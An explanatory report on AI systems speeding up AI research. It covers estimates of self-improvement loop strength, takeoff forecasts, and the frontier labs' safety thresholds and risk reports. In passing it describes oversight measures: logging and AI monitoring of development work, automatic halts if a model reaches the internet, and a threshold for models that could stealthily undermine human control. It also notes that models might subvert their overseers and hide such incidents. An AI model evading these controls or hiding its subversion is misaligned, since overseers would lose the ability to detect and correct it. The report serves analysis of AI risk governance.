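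The estimate of the actual gain, about 9%, comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools did not clearly raise productivity. If Anthropic's staff now produce four times as much with AI, as they reported in a survey, each of the 16 points raised their output by about 9%. Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

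A loop of this strength would still speed up research considerably. An initial gain would lead to a second 0.56 times as large, a third 0.31 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the initial gain. A laboratory's progress could therefore double, as Anthropic's apparently has, without leading to an explosion.

The loop strength in mid-2026 was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also describes what staff produce, but research effort depends on compute as well. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the total, and the loop strength falls to about 0.28.

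Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is more pessimistic about the loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to become roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He illustrates this with the same economic model, and if its other numbers stay the same, his estimate implies that AI raised total research productivity by only about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points. That is well below what Anthropic's staff reported, but technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, so Naam's implied figure isn't unreasonable for mid-2026.

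Naam also argues that developers may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown even faster. Neither can keep growing this fast for long. When their growth slows, AI will have to make up for the loss before it can speed up progress. Researchers could then become much more productive without any acceleration at all.

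Naam wrote in a heading of his late September 2026 essay that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's November report on Anthropic weakens that claim. Cotra's estimate that researchers at Anthropic are now about ten times as productive also suggests a stronger loop than Naam's. But if labour again accounts for half of research effort, even a tenfold gain spread over 16 points gives a loop strength of only about 0.47. The true figure would be lower, because the newest models have gained more than 16 points.

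These calculations all use averages, so they understate the loop's current strength if recent models have helped more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think they have. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since those early models could hardly help them. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

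Anthropic could directly test whether the self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one index point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7 raised the company's research productivity by 15%, the loop was already strong enough.

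## How fast a takeoff do researchers and forecasters expect?

Most of the forecasters treat a fast takeoff as a serious possibility, and a few expect it. In November 2026, one well-known forecaster put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and another put it at more than 50%. Several people have moved their predicted dates earlier this autumn, largely because of METR's report on Anthropic. The main surveys of AI researchers predate that report, so they can't show whether researchers more widely have also changed their views.

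### Two forecasts in one

Many quoted figures combine a forecast of when AI will automate AI research with a forecast of how fast progress will be afterwards. The chance of an intelligence explosion by a given date is roughly the chance of automation by then multiplied by the chance that automation quickly leads to an explosion. Someone who thinks full automation before 2029 is 40% likely, and has a 50% chance of quickly leading to an explosion, should put the combined chance at 20%. Someone who thinks automation is only 20% likely but would certainly cause an explosion arrives at the same figure. If a laboratory automated its research next year, the first person would expect an explosion with 50% probability, while the second would be certain of one.

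A conditional forecast estimates what would follow if a particular event happened, separately from how likely that event is. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records of predicting other kinds of events.

METR asked about a threefold acceleration, in which AI would progress as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. It measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. For example, a model trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much compute to reach the same performance, is a fourfold gain.

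The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the original gap seems to have come mostly from superforecasters' doubts that AI would get that far in time. The experts went above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and even then some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

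These medians are fragile because they come from 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts date from August 2025, and METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has doubled. That estimate covers one company and uses a different measure, so it doesn't show which group was right.

### What AI researchers say

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 people, who were the ones to agree out of 182 invited. The interviewers found seven of them through searches for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and other interviewees. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies,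 nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. These counts are weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had thought about the question. Calling a risk severe also doesn't mean expecting it to happen. Sixteen of the researchers doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 both expressed such doubts and called the risk severe.

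The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people. They did not say whether this would take months or decades, so a researcher could agree that an explosion was possible and still expect a slow takeoff.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, whereas academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce paradigm-changing ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

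Each group also had explanations for why the other was wrong. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another fail. Sceptics replied that the companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that talking about an intelligence explosion could make a person look like "a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies.

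AI agents now do hands-on research much more independently than they did at the time of those interviews, so the company researchers were closer to right about that kind of work. The PhD student's objection has held up better, because models are still much weaker at choosing problems than at running experiments.

Larger surveys mostly provide dates for the arrival of advanced AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. The respondents' median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at every task, by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a similar survey in 2022 had given 2060, and that researchers' answers change substantially with the wording of the question. The 2047 date is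 within the range of 2040 to 2050 that experts gave in an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive moved by 13 years between two surveys, so they are weak evidence about the exact date. They don't provide any evidence about takeoff speed, because someone who expects human-level AI in 2047 could expect superintelligence a month or 50 years later.

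### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, all within 2027. This would require automated coders to speed up research a great deal, each gain to help produce the next, and any shortage of chips or good ideas to come too late to stop the process.

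The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, though many readers took it to be their central estimate. Their medians were later. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spread the rest over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

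In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The other authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four out of five futures would be slower.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% of the predicted pace. By the same arithmetic, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the takeoff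 would run from about August 2027 to December 2028.

These dates assume that the existing pace continues. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in chips and staff to make the dates later, but AI's contribution to research could make them earlier. As of December 2026, progress has been slower than the scenario predicted on most of what they could measure, but the scenario did not predict a takeoff before 2027.

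### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario did, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

By April 2026, forecast dates were getting earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system qualifies when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

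Some of that change came from data. METR's time horizon was growing faster than the group had assumed, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The rest came from his judgement of what AI would need to do before it could replace programmers. He had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one-year tasks.

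In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. For example, if AI made programmers twice as fast, uplift minus 1 would be 1, and three doublings would raise it to 8, making them nine times as fast. Uplift is more clearly connected to research than time horizon is, but the method depends on knowing the current uplift, which companies mostly learn by asking their staff.

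The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This is consistent with the 75% figure, because models could be less capable than the scenario predicted by now and still be speeding up research more than it predicted.

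All the forecasters in the group now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. At this milestone, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. This isn't quite full automation, because keeping some people alongside the AI researchers could still improve results.

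They used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising research gain from each index point | July or December 2027 |
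| Keep only the runs of the main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these methods depend on a few months of data from one company, and METR itself would not be surprised if Anthropic's acceleration were only 1.3-fold. If part of the rise was a one-time jump when Mythos arrived, extending the recent trend in a straight line will give dates that are too early.

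Another problem is that Lifland and colleagues got the February date by keeping only the rare model runs that correctly predicted a speed-up of this size by November. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive, the model had given this less than a 4% chance. An observation this unexpected may mean that the model needs rebuilding, and the group lists possible reasons for the model's failure without settling on one. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later.

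The group's members also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A member who thought a superhuman AI researcher was 70% likely in 2027, and this broader AI 50% likely, would be forecasting a fast takeoff. If the AI researcher arrived that year, they would give the broader AI about a 70% chance of following before the year ended.

### Individual forecasts

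METR's report also influenced the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in 2026 would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI was a couple of years, possibly only a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expects automation to bring so much progress in one year that AI will match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, perhaps in 2027 and by 2030 at the latest.

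Patel asked what AI's rapid progress in fields where a program can check the answer implied for AI research. That progress is strong evidence to expect similar gains in engineering and small experiments, which produce scores, but weaker evidence for gains in deciding what to work on. Patel still holds his earlier doubts. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he maintains that models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive, and that people who expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work misunderstand what automating a job requires.

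AI research could still be among the first fields to be automated. Chan and colleagues point out that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have unmatched data on how they do this research, and automating it would give them a major advantage over competitors.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects slower progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040. This is consistent with his 20% because his forecast allows for both a very early explosion and a long wait.

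Both men thought the difference between their probabilities was fairly small, since even a 20% chance would require a serious plan. Their expectations for 2027 are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, takes a position between them. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks the people who suddenly changed their minds should have done so sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress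 for months.

Paul Christiano's forecast is perhaps the most surprising, because he led the gradualist side of the older dispute. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. This doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier view, which was about how gradually research and the economy would speed up, not how soon AI could become dangerous.

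Discussions of takeoff often cite forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but these don't predict how fast AI will improve. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. Someone could accept both forecasts and expect decades of gradual improvement after AGI. They could also expect an intelligence explosion from a system that was excellent at AI research but still too narrow to count as AGI.

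In September 2026, Chan and colleagues instead discussed what automation might lead to, without giving a probability or date for an explosion. The 22 authors include company researchers and academics, so members of both groups that Field and colleagues found to disagree were willing to call an explosion possible. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that the authors also consider it far from certain. Their estimate of a tenfold acceleration in about a year and a half assumes full automation and no new bottlenecks, so it is not a prediction for mid-2028.

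The table separates the two halves of each forecast.

| Forecaster | When will AI automate AI research? | What will follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best researchers within a couple of years | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 |
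| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Broader superintelligence quickly |
| Erdil | No separate date | About 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 |
| Christiano | No separate date | One-in-three chance of government-toppling superintelligence within a year |
| Chan and colleagues | Most of it within a few years, possibly all | An explosion is possible; no probability |
| Hassabis and Legg | AGI dates only | No forecast |

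### Whose forecasts have been accurate?

Over the past 18 months, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that anything the leaders predicted within 6 months would typically have taken 6 to 18 months.

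One forecast in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, was particularly clearly too low. The median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 problems, and earlier models had together already solved three, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers were a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

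This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that the automation of AI research is far off, especially those from superforecasters. It is much less useful for predicting what happens after automation, because nobody has yet automated an AI laboratory and forecasters therefore have no record on that question.

Short-term accuracy doesn't show which forecasters are right about the longer term. Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. Eli Lifland and Erdil could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades, because they disagree about how much real-world change high scores would bring.

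### Timing, bottlenecks and the wider world

Forecasters disagree least about whether AI will take over more research, and more about how soon it will do all of it. The past year's evidence has favoured the earlier dates. Better measurements of AI at work could narrow this disagreement further, since the forecasts of METR's participants converged when they were told to assume strong AI performance on month-long projects.

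Evidence about bottlenecks is harder to get. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was recognising the good ones.

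John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, makes a similar point in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). He says that developers have used older models to help build newer ones for years, and that experiments in using AI to improve AI have produced minor gains but no big creative leaps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, responds that the companies are now much closer to such leaps, based on Anthropic's figures for the share of research AI does. But those figures measure how independently AI works, so they aren't direct evidence about its creativity, which is what Thickstun doubts.

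Researchers and forecasters disagree most about how quickly more capable AI would change the world. METR asked its participants about four extreme events, including global energy use halving or doubling within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each event a chance above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each a chance below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress accelerated threefold or tenfold, but the gap between them did not close.

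The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that transformation. Chan and colleagues similarly write that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Two people could therefore agree that AI will go from human-level to vastly superhuman within months and still disagree about whether most people would notice much difference that year.

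## What do the developers' safety rules require as AI takes over AI research?

The rules mostly require tighter security, closer monitoring and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they rarely require a developer to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that ties specific safeguards to specific AI capabilities, and all three include thresholds for AI that does AI research. Outsiders have closely examined only Anthropic's. They think Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold in July 2026, a month before the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

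| Developer | Threshold | Must development stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Only in circumstances that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a skilled research engineer would | No, but release has to wait for safeguards |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI can do AI research without people | Yes, until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
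| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster | No, but release and risky internal uses need approval |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | No, but release and risky internal uses need approval |

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has revised it several times. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic's models can cross the threshold in two ways. One is full automation, meaning the models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

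The other is "dramatic acceleration". For this to apply, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest the company has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Finally, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

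Doubling the pace of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose more compute and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together. At double the pace, the year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough to double the pace of progress.

The February 2026 version described compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the pace of AI progress itself. In July it added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only made up for slower growth in chips and staff, keeping progress at its old pace, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It excluded this case because the two effects could go on cancelling out. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic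 recursive self-improvement, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

For models past the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, misconduct by staff or models, and training that conflicts with Claude's published constitution. It also plans ambitious security research, regular alignment assessments, and an internal team that is better than outside bug hunters at getting around its safeguards. It would report publicly on all of this, with at least one independent reviewer.

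Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the whole industry. A developer should make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor any employee, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

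This reasoning led Anthropic to drop its earlier promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or loses the lead. If all its competitors at this level have strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor lacks strong protections, although Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any situation.

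### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, measured against how the researchers worked in 2024. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September sounds close to this description.

OpenAI's Critical level means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider this level reached if there were a superhuman AI research scientist, or if AI produced a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. Its example is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. By this measure, a company moving at twice its old speed would still be far from Critical, though it could have crossed Anthropic's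 threshold.

OpenAI will not release a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. This is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to requiring a stop, but OpenAI decides what counts as adequate, so the halt could be short.

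No OpenAI model had reached Critical in any category before September 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, but not for self-improvement, and OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards.

The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't explain how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 with no outside evaluators. Two outside organisations tested the model for biological risks and three for cybersecurity risks.

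Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the April 2025 framework after Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and published a separate document on how its practices fit laws such as California's.

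On 18 November OpenAI added controls for each stage of a model's development, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). It trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In research, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. Because the controls apply by stage, OpenAI can use them without first deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

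### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, covers Google DeepMind's models. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it in AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google gives no number for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

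Google tests its models for early signs of these abilities and sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level between assessments. It also uses records of how much AI has sped up its own research. That experience should be a good guide, because Google doesn't expect any outsider to try harder than it does to automate AI research. For weapons risks, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities.

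Google recommends stronger protection against theft for automation than for acceleration, using a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. For acceleration it recommends level 3, with measures such as preventing anyone from gaining access alone. For automation it recommends level 4, which may include isolating the model's weights and strengthening data-centre security. But it says the whole industry must adopt level 4, and it can accept weaker security if this matches what other companies apply to similar models.

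Google must also make a safety case, an argument that others can assess, before it releases such a model or puts it to high-risk internal use, which includes automating AI research. This rule is useful because recursive self-improvement could become dangerous inside a company before any customer has access to the model. But Google doesn't need this approval for further development, so it could keep training a stronger model while still assessing the current one.

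Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 treated misalignment and AI research as separate risks. The April version combines them and adds a lower level for models that might understand their situation well enough, and act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this an improvement overall but criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

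### Anthropic's February report

Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must also cover unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. At a minimum, this includes models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

On 10 February 2026, before the first report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, which concerned automating the work of entry-level researchers. But it said that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

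In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected to the weak staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace all the researchers.

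METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. The lack of public reports is weak evidence about work inside Anthropic, but many outside customers had been using the model for months by then.

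METR published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the public report. METR tells readers to rely on the original. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found significant problems.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models now scored close to the maximum on its best task-based tests.

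In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The speedup is relative to how fast the work would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

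METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure reliably, and a reader of the public report could easily have taken "less than two" to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

In its November review, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

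### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the study and Anthropic's policy that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed".

After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The case therefore probably depends on the pace of progress rather than on full automation.

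METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, which AP (2026) also reported. Its guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration easily meets the requirement that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of it. It is less clear that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration, because the pace might now hold steady if part of the rise was a single jump when Mythos arrived.

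The baseline is uncertain too. AI was already helping researchers somewhat during the earlier period METR used for comparison. Progress would have been slower without that help, which makes the true ratio higher. But if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, as METR thinks possible, the true ratio is lower. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable, but someone could accept METR's figures and still reject it.

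Anthropic does not seem to have replied to Cotra publicly. In November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies that it doesn't think it has done so yet.

If Anthropic agreed with Cotra, the clearest immediate change would be to outside review, which becomes compulsory once a risk report covers a model past the threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The commitments that depend on competitors would also take effect. Anthropic would not have to stop, and it had already launched its ambitious security projects by April.

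### Late, disputed and self-assessed

A threshold based on the pace of progress is hard to apply in time. METR published its review of the July models about 16 weeks after the date it assessed. If Anthropic were progressing twice as fast as before, it would have made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old pace in those 16 weeks. OpenAI's speed test could take even longer to apply. If "several months" means three, a laboratory working five times as fast would make 15 months' worth of progress before it met the test.

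Anthropic tries to avoid this delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement, and people already disagree about the measurements. Anthropic either crosses the threshold comfortably or misses it by a wide margin, depending on which of METR's analyses one uses.

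The baseline will probably become more uncertain over time, because once AI contributes to almost all research, nobody can observe how fast the same laboratory would progress without it. Kinniment and colleagues also found that AI's research abilities were getting harder to measure while improving rapidly.

Anthropic's July change creates another gap. Suppose AI did nearly all of a laboratory's research, but a shortage of chips kept progress at its old pace. Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration, and the models might not meet its test for full automation if they still needed a few people. Those people could still struggle to understand or check the AI's work.

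Each company also judges its own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, but the board and an independent trust must also approve a report if the case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic must seek outside review only once it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, though since April the trust has been able to request a review earlier.

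Outside reviewers have not always been free to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their October review or remove any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. Under the July policy, reviewers in a full external review may publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic, as long as they protect confidential information.

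A company can also change the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading laboratory whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to move the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects the laboratories to act on an obvious danger even if a model is technically below the threshold. Anthropic needed no outside permission for its July change, which took effect a week before the date that METR assessed. The company gave a sensible reason for the change, and there is no evidence that it was trying to avoid the threshold.

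### Other ways to detect automation

Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, each with less demanding safeguards. A company could, for example, tighten its monitoring when AI did a quarter of its research and require outside approval at half. Less would then depend on a single disputed number. Google's alert thresholds and its new lower level for stealthy models work similarly.

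*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how much of AI R&D is automated and how that affects AI progress and human oversight. The indicators include the share of a company's research spending that goes to computing power instead of staff, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert the people or safeguards meant to control them.

Some of these measures could change before progress speeds up. If researchers went from writing code for half their week to reviewing AI's work for most of it, a company would know that automation had advanced even if a shortage of chips was holding back its models. But a rising share of spending on compute might only mean that chips had become more expensive, and a count of subversion incidents could fall because the models had become better at hiding them. Anthropic's list of things the public should be able to track has a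 similar purpose and includes the share of research that AI performs.

METR recommended that Anthropic survey more staff, give them more precise answer choices, and report indicators that would change earlier. The critics of OpenAI's threshold want independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed it, and want OpenAI to specify the required safeguards in advance. Independent evaluators would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but they would need the kind of internal data that Anthropic gave METR and then removed from the published report.

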